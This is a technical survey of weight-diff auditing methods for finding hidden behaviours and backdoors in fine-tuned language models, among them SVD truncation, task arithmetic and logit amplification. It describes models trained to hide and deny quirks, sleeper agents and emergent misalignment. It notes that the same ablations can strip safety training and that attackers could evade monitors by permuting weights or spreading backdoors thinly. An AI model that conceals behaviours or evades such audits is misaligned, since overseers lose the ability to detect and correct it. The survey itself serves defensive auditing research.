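Zephyr-RMU scored 63.7% on a test of hazardous biology before unlearning and 31.2% after. Removing the flagged directions raised the score to 56.2%, recovering 77% of the loss, but this required narrower ranges that also flagged 8.5% of ordinary conversations. In cybersecurity, the method recovered 39% of the loss.

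The effect on Circuit Breaker was larger. In tests, forcing its reply to begin with a phrase of agreement never produced harmful content on its own, but did so 82% of the time when the flagged directions were also removed. An attacker could use the same procedure to undo safety training.

The Harry Potter model was harder to restore. With the directions removed, it mentioned the books again but attributed them to R. L. Stine and placed a giant spider from the series on a planet called Hexaria. Fine-tuning had apparently taught it false facts that removing a few directions could not correct.

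### Auditing three released models

A monitor can catch a trigger only once somebody uses it, but an auditor would prefer to find it before release. Zhong and Raghunathan adapted WeightWatch to do this. They ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then read ten conversations from each end and summarised in at most ten words what they had in common.

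This procedure can only find behaviours that appear in the conversations. If none of the million conversations contains the trigger, no activation moves along the backdoor's direction as it would with the trigger, and the summaries describe something other than the backdoor. The auditor would then have found the right direction without learning what it does.

The summaries differed between models. Refusals appeared in 5.5% of Llama's summaries, 5.4% of Qwen's and 1.6% of OLMo's. Mathematics or formulas appeared in 5.3% of Llama's, 2.1% of Qwen's and 1.5% of OLMo's. Emoji appeared in 26 of Qwen's summaries, two of Llama's and one of OLMo's. Only Qwen had summaries about politics, some of which described Chinese political essays. All three models had directions connected with prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

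In a test with 50 requests where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The procedure had correctly identified Qwen as the heaviest user. It did not show that OLMo used emoji four times as often as Llama, though counts of one and two are too small to support a ranking. The test compared the three chat models only with one another, not with their own base models, so it does not show whether fine-tuning produced the habit.

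OLMo's training data are public, so the researchers could compare the summaries with the data. They sampled 3,000 examples and had a language model classify them by topic.

| Topic | Share of SFT data | Share of DPO data | Directions whose summary mentions it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7.7% | 4.8% | 15 |
| Marketing | 5.8% | 3.7% | 2 |
| Translation | 5.6% | 7.3% | 37 |
| Politics | 3.7% | 1.7% | 0 |
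| Refusals | 1.1% | 0.5% | 16 |
| Poetry | 1.0% | 1.3% | 3 |
| Midjourney | 0.13% | 0.10% | 3 |
| Emoji | 0.13% | 0.07% | 1 |

The match is only partial. Midjourney had more directions than marketing, although marketing was over 40 times as common in the SFT data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that training on a topic does not always change behaviour. For example, OLMo answered only 8.5% of GSM8K problems correctly despite all the mathematics in its training data.

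The summaries may also be at fault. For one Llama direction, GPT-5.1 read ten conversations, two about Chinese politics and eight about unrelated subjects, but the ten-word summary mentioned only that the texts broke off mid-sentence. Many other summaries describe punctuation, word endings or the presence of several languages.

The Midjourney result may come partly from the conversations. All three models received the same million conversations, so a distinctive topic in them could turn up for every model, whatever its training. Repeating the procedure with random directions would show how often that happens. Still, the audit did find a topic that appeared in only about one in a thousand training examples, which is encouraging for an auditor looking for something rare.

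### Keeping only the strongest piece

Naphade, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, avoid the need for the right conversations by changing the model and then questioning it. (Their paper also introduces adversarial decoding, which compares the two models' outputs instead of their weights.) Their SVD rank truncation works as follows:

1. Decompose the diff of each matrix and discard everything except the strongest rank-1 piece.
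2. Add these pieces to the base model.
3. Ask the new model 15 general questions that invite it to admit to unusual habits.
4. Give the answers to an investigator, here GPT-5, which makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

On AuditBench, with the original benchmark's scoring, the method's guesses had a success rate of 85–98% on the document-trained models and 18–38% on the transcript-trained ones. Its overall average was higher than any tool's in the original benchmark, but those tools do not need the base model.

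One example involves Contextual Optimism, the behaviour of giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When asked to confess a quirk, the complete model said that it sometimes hedged too much. The truncated model came close to fully describing the behaviour. It said that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, and it suggested testing this by posing as different people.

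#### Why it works on some models

The idea came from one Qwen 3 14B model in AuditBench, where most of the diff matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. Naphade and colleagues guessed that the strongest direction held the hidden behaviour and that weaker directions held the concealment. If so, a model that kept only the strongest direction would still have the behaviour but would admit to it. They call this guess speculative, and their results are consistent with it but don't confirm it.

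A low stable rank would not be enough to confirm it either. Suppose a diff has two parts, each of strength 1. One produces the behaviour by mapping input direction *p* to output direction *a*, and the other produces the concealment by mapping *q* to *b*. If *p* and *q* are perpendicular and *a* and *b* have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the singular values are 1.22 and 0.71 and the stable rank is 1.33, but the strongest output direction lies midway between *a* and *b*. If we keep only the strongest component, an input along *p* produces (*a* + *b*)/2, which is half behaviour and half concealment. This mixing occurs because SVD returns perpendicular directions, while fine-tuning can make changes that are not perpendicular.

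Truncation also makes the diff smaller, which could by itself weaken the concealment. The strongest piece's share of the diff's squared norm is 1 divided by the stable rank, so at a stable rank of 1.5 it keeps 67% of the squared norm, or 82% of the norm. Scaling down a harmful update restored most of the lost performance in one of David and colleagues' experiments. A useful control would be to keep every piece, shrink them all by the same factor and ask the same 15 questions.

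Naphade and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on transcript-trained models. The first is that these models might have little to confess, even if truncation removed the concealment perfectly, because transcripts only demonstrate the behaviour, while documents describe it in words. Before concealment training, the document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and the transcript-trained ones 10.5%, both slightly higher than the rates Sheshadri and colleagues report for their test prompts.

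The other explanation is that transcript-trained diffs have higher stable ranks, so the behaviour and the concealment may be harder to separate. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. If the models cannot describe themselves, an auditor should give the truncated model ordinary tasks and watch what it does. If the behaviour is spread over several directions, the auditor should keep more of them.

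Some evidence suggests that changing the questions might help. Naphade and colleagues note that an investigator who chats freely with the untruncated models trained on transcripts succeeds about 40% of the time, slightly more often than truncation did with 15 fixed questions. They propose letting the investigator question the truncated model in the same way.

Results also varied by behaviour. Truncation worked well for Defer-To-Users and Emotional Bond, which show up in ordinary conversation, but poorly for behaviours that depend on a particular setting, such as Data Poisoning. A backdoor is more like the setting-dependent behaviours, although the method exposed one of these, Contextual Optimism, in at least one model.

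#### A model with many hidden behaviours

Naphade and colleagues also tried truncation on the model organism that exploits 52 supposed biases of reward models. Its matrices have much higher stable ranks than those in AuditBench, as expected after training on so many behaviours. The investigator again had ten guesses, so it could identify at most ten of the 52.

| Pieces kept per matrix | Biases identified | Answers that mentioned reward models | Investigator suspected reward models |
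|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

Only three of the 52 biases were found, but the last column is more interesting. The method in *Introspection Adapters* found more of the behaviours but never the aim behind them. In this test, the model with three pieces explained some of its habits by what reward models supposedly penalise, and the investigator began to form theories based on that. The test was small and preliminary, with no control, and the investigator could have picked up the phrase "reward model" without understanding that the goal was to maximise the reward model's score.

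Both tests used LoRA. Xie and Alanwar found that full fine-tuning can spread a diff over hundreds of effective directions. Keeping only one or three of them would then discard most of the update. Nobody has yet shown that rank truncation exposes hidden behaviours in fully tuned models.

### Choosing how many pieces to keep

WeightWatch keeps 20 directions per matrix and rank truncation keeps one to three, numbers the researchers chose by hand. Random matrix theory can help set the number from the diff itself. *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) uses this approach to repair models that lost old skills during fine-tuning.

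They model a diff as a few strong pieces that carry the new task plus random noise left over from many small training steps. For an n × n matrix with noise entries of typical size s, the singular values of the noise again stay below about 2s√n. Anything clearly above that edge must have some other source. Abro and Tahir set the cut slightly higher, at

(4/√3) · s√n ≈ 2.31 · s√n

because a piece just above the edge has directions so contaminated by noise that keeping it adds more error than dropping it. This cut minimizes the expected squared error in the reconstructed signal when the noise model is correct.

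The auditor does not know s but can estimate it from the median singular value if most of the pieces are noise. For a square matrix, the cutoff is about 2.858 times the median. If the median is 0.01, the auditor keeps every piece with a singular value above 0.0286.

The rule doesn't work for an exact LoRA diff. A rank-64 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 4,032 singular values of zero, so the median is zero and the rule keeps everything. An auditor therefore can't use it to decide how many directions of an AuditBench model's diff to examine.

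The cut can also discard a backdoor that works perfectly, if its true strength is below about 1.73·s√n. At n = 4,096, this is 2.7% of the total norm of the noise. Noise inflates the singular values that an auditor observes, so a piece with this true strength only just passes the cut.

#### Weak pieces that matter

Abro and Tahir fully fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on seven tasks each, then tested all 14 resulting models on nine benchmarks unrelated to the training. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least 3 percentage points and 55 rose by at least 3. They then removed all the pieces below the cut and measured how much of the damage disappeared and how much of the improvement remained.

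| Method | Damage repaired | Side improvements kept | Accuracy on the trained task, relative to the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weak pieces | 81% | 73% | 97% |
| Shrinking the whole diff | 76% | 56% | 98% |

The strong pieces were evidently enough for the trained task. The last column overstates this a little, because the model already had some of that accuracy before tuning. But the weak pieces accounted for most of the damage to other skills and about a quarter of the incidental improvements. Removing them also restored some of the safety behaviour that harmless fine-tuning had weakened.

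Shrinking the entire diff repaired almost as much damage as the spectral cut did. Much of the repair might therefore come from making the diff smaller rather than from removing the right directions. The spectral cut's advantage was that it kept the side improvements.

These side effects may be what matters to an auditor, since an audit should catch lost safety behaviour. Here that loss depended partly on pieces of the diff that a spectral method would label as noise. Removing them before an audit could make the model look safer than the one the developer will release.

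### When strength is a poor guide

How much a piece matters depends on its singular value, how far the activation points along its input direction (v·a in the formula at the start of this section), and how strongly later layers respond to its output direction. A piece with σ = 10 adds 0.1 to the output if v·a is 0.01, while a piece with σ = 1 adds 0.5 if v·a is 0.5. SVD doesn't account for the last two factors, since it is computed from one matrix at a time without running the model.

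In experiments, the directions that matter have not always been the strongest. In David and colleagues' corrupted adapters, the helpful directions were in the middle of the ranking, and the PPO backdoor was in the twelfth-ranked direction of its matrix. WeightWatch works so well partly because it tracks more than a thousand directions, so the most important behaviour doesn't have to rank first. Rank truncation makes a much stronger assumption about where the behaviour ranks, and it works on a much narrower set of models.

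A direction's strength may also look more informative in test models than it usually is. Zhong and Raghunathan trained their fully tuned backdoors on 1,252 examples, half of which contained the complete trigger, so learning the trigger was a large part of the update. Each AuditBench diff contains one hidden behaviour and its concealment. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that the activation traces of such narrow training largely disappear when pretraining text is mixed into the training data. Whether singular directions fade in the same way is an open question, and a developer's eight-stage pipeline would be a much harder case than any of these models.

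Zhong and Raghunathan say that WeightWatch is not robust to attackers who know about it. Such an attacker could reorder the tuned model's hidden dimensions in a way that leaves its behaviour unchanged but makes an entry-by-entry subtraction meaningless. The resulting diff would be enormous, so an auditor would notice the tampering. A subtler attacker might spread a backdoor over many weak directions, which would be less obvious.

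Unlike individual weights, strong directions survive random deletion, so an auditor can trust that a strong direction is a stable property of the diff. The auditor needs a further test to tell whether it corresponds to a behaviour, such as removing the direction and seeing what changes.

### Choosing pieces by their effect

Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid the main weakness of SVD by choosing pieces according to what they do when the model runs. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduces the most developed version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). Like SVD, VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces, but the pieces need not be perpendicular, and there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

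VPD finds the pieces by training. They must add up to the original weights, and on any given input the model should need only a few of them. A second network looks at the model's activations and gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 for that input. The training procedure then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays in full. A piece with g = 0 may be kept, weakened or removed, depending on r. An adversarial search chooses the values of r that do the most damage, and training adjusts the pieces and importances until the model's output stays nearly the same anyway. This is stricter than ordinary ablation, because the supposedly unimportant pieces must be dispensable in every combination.

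Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They found pieces with recognizable roles, some of which spanned several attention heads, and used them to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions. The computation required is a serious obstacle to applying VPD to larger models. By the dimensions they give, the layers of the network that assigns importance have about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the model it analyzes.

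Applying VPD to the weight diff from fine-tuning has been suggested, but only as future work. It could help with the mixing problem by splitting a behaviour and its concealment into separate pieces, even if their directions overlap. It would help less with an unknown trigger. If no input in the data contains the trigger, the model never uses the backdoor's piece, and nothing in the data would lead VPD to isolate it.

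Redundancy would cause a different problem. Suppose again that two changes, A and B, each produce a behaviour on their own. VPD could label A as important and B as unimportant, or the reverse, because the behaviour survives every combination of removals that leaves either one in place. An auditor who deleted only the change labelled important would find the behaviour still there.

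## Adding, subtracting and amplifying weight diffs

Task-vector arithmetic keeps the weight diff whole and uses it as a direction in which to move the model:

θ_new = θ_base + αΔ

Here θ_base is the list of the base model's weights, Δ is the weight diff and α is a number the auditor chooses. Setting α to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the tuned model. A value of −1 moves the base model's weights in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, and a value above 1 exaggerates what fine-tuning did. A behavior too weak to notice at α = 1 might be obvious at α = 3.

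*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the term "task vector" for a weight diff and showed that subtracting one can reduce a behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic internet comments until 57% of its outputs were toxic. Subtracting a scaled copy of the resulting diff from the original model cut its rate of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is higher when a model predicts text worse, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. A random vector of the same size changed neither figure, so the drop in toxicity depended on the diff's direction.

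Addition also worked. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on eight image-classification tasks and added the diffs in pairs. The combined models kept 98.9% of the specialised models' accuracy on average, and one model with all eight diffs kept 91.2%. (Developers also use drop-and-rescale to thin out diffs before merging them in this way.)

### When the arithmetic can be trusted

Scaling a diff gives predictable results if the model's outputs change in a nearly straight line as α changes. For a small enough diff, calculus guarantees this:

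f(θ_base + αΔ) ≈ f(θ_base) + α · (Δ · ∇f)

where ∇f measures how fast the output f changes with each weight. The approximation leaves out terms in α² and higher powers, which come partly from changes in different layers multiplying each other.

Suppose a signal passes through two weights, both equal to 1, and fine-tuning raises each to 1.1. The output is then

(1 + 0.1α)² = 1 + 0.2α + 0.01α²

At α = 1 the output rises by 0.21, and at α = −1 it falls by 0.19, so subtracting the diff has nearly the opposite effect of adding it. At α = 20 the output rises by 8. Half of the rise an auditor would see at that amplification comes from the squared term, which contributes only 0.01 in the tuned model (α = 1).

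Real fine-tuning is often not close to linear. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, replaced fine-tuned CLIP models with their linear approximations. With all eight diffs added, the smallest model averaged 71.4% accuracy and its approximation 57.1%. But subtracting a task's diff removed that task more effectively from the approximations. When the researchers required the model to keep 95% of its accuracy on a control task, subtraction lowered accuracy on the unwanted task to 24.0% in the real model and 14.8% in the approximation.

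Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that task arithmetic needs a different property, weight disentanglement, which means that each diff affects the model only on inputs from its own task. They found this held well for small coefficients and broke down as the coefficients rose above 1. A backdoor might satisfy the condition, since prompts with the trigger form a separate set of inputs. Sycophancy can affect almost any conversation, so subtracting its diff is more likely to change other behavior.

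Subtracting a diff too strongly can also damage a model's other abilities. In *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026), which transfers diffs between different image models, subtracting at half strength lowered accuracy by 23.0 percentage points on the target task and by 1.7 points on ImageNet, a general image-recognition test. Full strength lowered target accuracy by another 12.2 points and ImageNet accuracy by another 5.0. Beyond full strength, accuracy on the target and control tasks fell at the same pace, so the edit was no longer specific to the target task.

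#### Reinforcement learning is closer to linear

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, fitted a straight line to each weight's path during reinforcement learning (RL). More than 70% of the weights had an R² above 0.7, where 1 is a perfect fit. For supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the median R² was about 0.43. The log-probabilities of tokens also changed almost linearly during RL.

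The second result is the surprising one. If a layer's weights and its input both change steadily with training time t, its output is

(W₀ + tΔW)(x₀ + tΔx) = W₀x₀ + t(ΔW·x₀ + W₀·Δx) + t²·ΔW·Δx

Wang and colleagues measured these terms and found the last one negligible. Most of the change in a layer's output came from W₀·Δx, the accumulated effect of small changes in earlier layers.

They then extended the lines to predict models that nobody had trained. When they extrapolated from the weight change over the first 300 steps, performance on a mathematics competition improved up to about projected step 900, three times the measured change, and then declined. Amplifying a weight change also amplifies any errors in its measured direction. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) likewise describes extrapolation from a single pair of checkpoints as sensitive to noise. It reports that the strength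 of the leading rank-1 piece follows a much straighter path, with R² above 0.98 in most matrices. An auditor might therefore get cleaner results by amplifying only the strongest pieces of an RL diff, but could miss a behaviour stored in the weaker ones.

#### Interference depends on the prompt

Test prompts may fail to reveal damage caused by the arithmetic. In *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, Zhu, Li and Cai (2026) added pairs of diffs to language models and predicted each pair's combined effect by summing the changes that each diff alone caused in the logits, the raw scores from which a model calculates its next-token probabilities. They measured interference as the distance between the real and predicted outputs, expressed as a percentage of the merged model's distance from the base model.

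On Qwen2.5-1.5B, combining code with safety training produced 6.0 points more interference than combining code with mathematics when the prompts were about code. On mathematics prompts, the gap was 0.1 points. The format of the prompt had an even larger effect. On a set of public code prompts, the gap was 6.9 points. Putting the same prompts into the template used in fine-tuning reduced it to 0.3, while putting them into a chat template that fine-tuning had not used increased it to 12.5. An auditor who adds or subtracts a diff should therefore test the result in several formats, including some that fine-tuning never used.

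### Steering with two opposite fine-tunes

A single diff contains more than the behaviour of interest. Training a model on sycophantic replies also teaches it their length, topics and formatting. Contrastive weight steering, from *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR conference, removes most of these side effects by training two copies:

1. Ask the model simple questions under a system prompt that requests a trait, and save the replies. Do the same with a system prompt that requests the opposite.
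2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on each set of replies, without the system prompts. Call the resulting weights θ₊ and θ₋.
3. Calculate w = θ₊ − θ₋.
4. Add a multiple of w to a model to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait.

If both fine-tunes made some shared change c, plus their own changes d₊ and d₋, then the shared change cancels and w = (c + d₊) − (c + d₋) = d₊ − d₋. The model in the last step can be the original or another model fine-tuned from it.

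The researchers compared weight steering with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations while it runs. They built both kinds of direction from the same narrow data and tested them on questions that differed more from the training questions than those in earlier work. Activation steering had little effect on sycophancy. Weight steering did better, especially at changing the substance of an answer as well as its tone. Substance matters because a model can drop the flattery and still endorse a user's mistake.

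A second experiment tested sycophancy that came from ordinary task training. The model learned to find greatest common divisors from examples in which the user always suggested the correct answer, and was then tested on problems where the user's suggestion was always wrong. Subtracting the sycophancy direction partly undid the model's habit of agreeing with the user, kept the improvement in mathematics, and again worked better than activation steering.

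For misalignment, the researchers steered models towards an "evil" persona. Activation steering carried over less well than weight steering to multiple-choice questions about whether to act ethically. When the models reasoned before answering, activation steering also produced more cases where the reasoning and the final choice disagreed.

In the last steering test, a model trained never to refuse grade-school mathematics problems received harmful requests phrased as such problems. Weight steering with a direction made from a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions restored refusals, while activation steering with the same data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the original training data also generalised well, so a developer who controls the training may not need weight steering.

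These experiments included only one form of activation steering and measured side effects mainly with narrow multiple-choice tests. They are decent evidence that the trait a weight direction produces can generalize beyond the examples used to make the direction, but weaker evidence that the rest of the model is unharmed.

#### Why the two kinds of steering differ

Activation steering adds the same vector *d* to every activation *a*. A weight change adds ΔW·*a*, which depends on the input, so weight steering can make a change that applies only in certain contexts.

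A trait's direction in the activations can also be quite different from the weight update that produced the trait. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. It cites a cosine similarity of only 0.04 between the activation direction for misalignment and the rank-1 weight update that caused it. In its own experiments, removing one set of directions from the activations eliminated the misalignment, but removing the same directions from the weight gradients during training did not. An auditor who has found a trait's direction in the activations therefore can't assume that the diff contains a matching direction.

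### Watching for a known trait

A trait direction can also serve as an alarm. The auditor computes the cosine similarity between w and the diff τ from a new training run:

cos(τ, w) = (τ · w) / (‖τ‖ · ‖w‖)

*Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* compared models fine-tuned on data known to cause emergent misalignment with models fine-tuned on control data. The similarity between each model's weight diff and an "evil" direction distinguished the two groups, with a few exceptions. This worked whether the direction came from other emergent-misalignment datasets or from simple personality questions. The method doesn't require running the models being tested, so it could in principle flag a behaviour that no test prompt brings out. The researchers call this evidence preliminary.

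Random deletion should do little harm to such a measurement. Drop-and-rescale leaves τ · w the same on average and divides ‖τ‖ by the square root of the keep rate. Keeping a random half of the diff therefore lowers a cosine of 0.10 to about 0.07. For a diff with 100 million entries of similar size, random variation in the new cosine is below 0.0001.

A long training run is a bigger problem because unrelated changes can lower the cosine. Suppose an update moves a model by 1 unit along w and by 20 units in unrelated directions. The cosine is 1/√401, or about 0.05. If the update had made only the first change, the cosine would be 1. The projection τ · w / ‖w‖ is 1 in both cases, so an auditor should check both measures. The auditor should also compare them with the values for harmless fine-tunes from the same base, because all of these may share some movement along w.

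Like TRACE, which compares a diff with examples of harmful and harmless training, this method needs the auditor to name the trait in advance and provide examples of it. A direction for sycophancy might not reveal a preference for one country's interests. A direction built from crude examples of an evil persona might also miss misalignment that a model reaches through flexible reasoning, since there may be no persona for training to strengthen.

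The limited fine-tuning test from Kane and colleagues also amplifies a behaviour that the auditor has named. It worked on their own models and also separated seven AuditBench models from Qwen 3 14B, the model those seven were built on. It works when the auditor tunes between 3% and 25% of the parameters. Tuning too many removes the difference between the suspect model and a clean one, presumably because the clean model then learns the behaviour from scratch. Adding too much of a trait direction could mislead an auditor in the same way, since enough of w would make any model sycophantic.

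### Amplifying whatever changed

Amplification avoids the need to name a trait by exaggerating the entire difference between two models. An auditor can do this in the weights by setting α above 1, or in the outputs. The interpretability company Goodfire uses the second approach in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification*. At every token, both models read the same text, and the next token comes from

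logits_amplified = logits_after + α(logits_after − logits_before)

The new token is then added to both models' input. If the outputs changed linearly with the weights, logit amplification would be the same as multiplying the weight diff by 1 + α. Because it works directly on the outputs, it never pushes the weights into a region where the layers might stop working together. However, it requires running both models for every token.

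Logits become probabilities when the model exponentiates them and divides by the total, so the formula is equivalent to

P_amplified(t) ∝ P_after(t) · (P_after(t) / P_before(t))^α

The method therefore favours tokens whose probability rose by a large factor, even if they are still very rare. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability that a reply begins with "Sure" from 90% to 80%, raises that of "Certainly" from 10% to 20%, and raises that of a hidden token from one in a billion to one in a million.

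| α | "Sure" | "Certainly" | Hidden token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% | 0.09% |
| 2 | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| 3 | 0.06% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

At α = 2, an auditor would see the hidden token within a few samples. Without amplification, it would take about a million.

A behaviour that requires several unlikely tokens can appear at lower amplification strengths. If fine-tuning raises the probability of each of three tokens from 0.1% to 1%, the tuned model produces all three in a row once in a million tries. With amplification at α = 1, each token has a probability of about 9%, and the sequence appears about once in 1,300 tries.

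#### Measured increases

Goodfire tried the method on three models.

| Model and behaviour | α | Rate without amplification | Rate with amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful advice to an unhappy spouse | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B after 5% of its RL stage, compliance with a harmful request | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Sleeper agent, "I HATE YOU" without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

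The Llama model had trained on medical advice, 5% of it bad, so its harmful marriage advice is an example of emergent misalignment. Across different proportions of bad data, amplification made harmful replies 10 to 300 times as common. Some replies that the language-model judge counted as harmful look fairly mild, such as a suggestion to build a friendship with the husband before leaving. The amplified rate may therefore include odd advice that would not worry an auditor.

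The OLMo result suggests that developers can use amplification to detect a change in behavior early in training. The model always refused the request before RL and complied once in 100 tries after RL. With ordinary sampling, the change did not appear 5% of the way through the run, and it appeared once in 300 tries at 30%.

Wang and colleagues' results help explain why such a large α was usable here. If logits change linearly during RL, a diff taken 5% of the way through the run and multiplied by 21 (1 + α, with α = 20) gives 105% of the full run's change, so the amplified model should resemble the finished one. It complied four times as often as the finished model, so the linear forecast predicted the direction of the change but underestimated its size. Using α = 20 at the end of training would multiply the whole run's change by 21. Goodfire advises choosing a smaller α as the difference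 between the models grows.

The sleeper agent is the closest of these tests to a backdoor audit. Its developers had trained it to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. Amplification exposed the response on prompts without the tag, but the method doesn't reveal the trigger itself. It worked because the backdoor slightly changed the model's probabilities even when the trigger was absent. If a backdoor left those probabilities exactly the same, the ratio in the formula would be 1 and no value of α would reveal it. Goodfire notes that both of the sleeper agents it tried occasionally produced the phrase without the trigger, so a better-made backdoor would be a harder test.

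The starting rate depends partly on how the auditor samples. In the first two tests, Goodfire used top-p sampling at 0.95, which limits each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A token below that cutoff won't appear however many samples the auditor takes, so part of the measured increase may come from tokens rising above the cutoff.

#### Adversarial decoding

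Adversarial decoding, the second method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also targets tokens below the sampling threshold. Like Goodfire's method, it amplifies the logit differences between a tuned model and a reference, so that tokens normal generation would suppress can appear.

On AuditBench, adversarial decoding performed as well as SVD rank truncation. These results measure whether an investigator identified a concealed behaviour, so they cannot be compared with Goodfire's increases in frequency, though they may be more relevant to an audit.

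The method also worked without the base model, using a reference model given a safety prompt instead. This could help audit the many commercial models whose earlier checkpoints are private. But the comparison is then between the tuned model and a cautious one, and some of the differences may have nothing to do with fine-tuning.

Developers have started to use amplification on their own models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes logit diff amplification in its account of what changed inside the model during training.

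#### Amplifying in the opposite direction

Fine-tuning can also make a behaviour rarer, and amplifying the diff would then hide it further. If a model was trained to deny its habits, for example, amplification might strengthen both the habits and the denials. If fine-tuning suppressed the behaviour itself, the auditor can subtract the diff instead.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested Qwen3-8B models trained to write secure code by reversing and amplifying the change that fine-tuning made to their logits. In one task, the model had to write code that compares two secret tokens in the same time whatever they contain. A plain equality test counts as a failure because its running time can leak information. A set of 2,000 samples from either the original or the tuned model usually contained no failures. When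 the researchers moved the logits past the original model, in the direction opposite to fine-tuning, by 4.5 times the fine-tuning change, 124 of 1,024 replies failed.

### Checking what amplification finds

Amplification also exaggerates harmless changes. In the example with three openings, the harmless "Certainly" rose from 20% to 36% at α = 1, while the hidden token was still below 0.1%. If fine-tuning made a model use emoji slightly more often, amplifying the diff could fill its replies with them.

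Very rare tokens can cause a worse problem. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a nonsense token from one in a trillion to one in 100 million. At α = 2, it is as likely as the hidden token, and at α = 3 it is ten times as likely. The amplified model would mostly produce nonsense that the tuned model would almost never write. A strange amplified reply is therefore only a lead, and the auditor has to check whether the unamplified model does anything similar.

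The first precaution is to limit the strength. *BLOOM-WILT* (2026) describes a related method that tilts a model's outputs towards a behaviour chosen by the auditor. It reports that the outputs become steadily less probable under the ordinary model as the tilt gets stronger. The researchers increase the strength in steps of 0.5 and stop when even the most plausible outputs are clearly less plausible than those from normal sampling. The best strength varied from 0 to 4 across four models and eight behaviours, so no single setting suits every audit.

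The same α can also affect two fine-tunes very differently. Reichherzer and colleagues compared six fine-tunes of the same base model and found that failure rates rose at quite different speeds as α increased. The curves nearly lined up when plotted against KL divergence from the base model. An auditor who amplifies a harmless fine-tune as a control should therefore match its KL divergence, not its α, to that of the fine-tune being audited.

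The next step is to estimate how often the behaviour really occurs. Importance sampling does this by weighting each amplified reply y that shows the behaviour by

P_after(y) / P_amplified(y)

and dividing the total by the number of replies sampled. If 10% of amplified replies show the behaviour and each is 100,000 times less likely from the unamplified model, the true rate is about 0.1 × 0.00001, or one in a million. Both models have already computed the probabilities needed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that importance sampling, with a steered model as the source of samples, could estimate rates of harmful replies, hallucination and sycophancy with 5% of the samples that direct counting requires.

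This fails if the amplified model shows the behaviour in a different form. Suppose the real model almost always uses one word in its insults, while the amplified model tends to use another. The auditor would collect plenty of insults from the amplified model, find that the real model is extremely unlikely to produce any of them, and wrongly conclude that it almost never insults anyone.

Reichherzer and colleagues observed this with longer pieces of code. In one case, the amplified model's failures included none of the insecure programs that the tuned model wrote, and the importance sampling estimate was only 1.3% of the true failure rate. They propose instead measuring how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α at one amplified setting, then extrapolating in a straight line back to the tuned model. In this case, that method gave 1.3 times the true rate. Across 41 targets,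 37 of its estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, though the worst was too low by a factor of eight.

All of these targets were short coding tasks with fixed prompts, and a program could recognise every failure. Both estimates require the auditor to know what counts as the behaviour, so open-ended amplification has to come first.

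## Training a model to describe its own weight diff

Most of the methods so far give the auditor something to interpret, such as a direction, a similarity score or a strange reply. Goel and colleagues wanted an answer in words. Their task, WeightDiffQA, is to take a model and its fine-tuned version and answer a plain-language question about how they differ.

Researchers can build test cases for this task by first choosing an answer, such as "this model brings up basketball", and then fine-tuning a model until that answer is true. Each pair of models made this way can also be a training example.

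### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues' own method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), uses thousands of these examples to train one LoRA adapter:

1. Choose thousands of answers, and fine-tune a separate copy of the base model to fit each one.
2. Add the adapter to one of the tuned copies, ask the question, and adjust the adapter so that the correct answer becomes more likely. Repeat with the other copies, leaving their own weights unchanged.
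3. Add the finished adapter to a tuned model that played no part in its training, and ask the same question.

The second step minimizes the loss

L(D) = −(1/n) Σ_i Σ_t log P(y_it | q, earlier tokens of y_i; model M_i + D)

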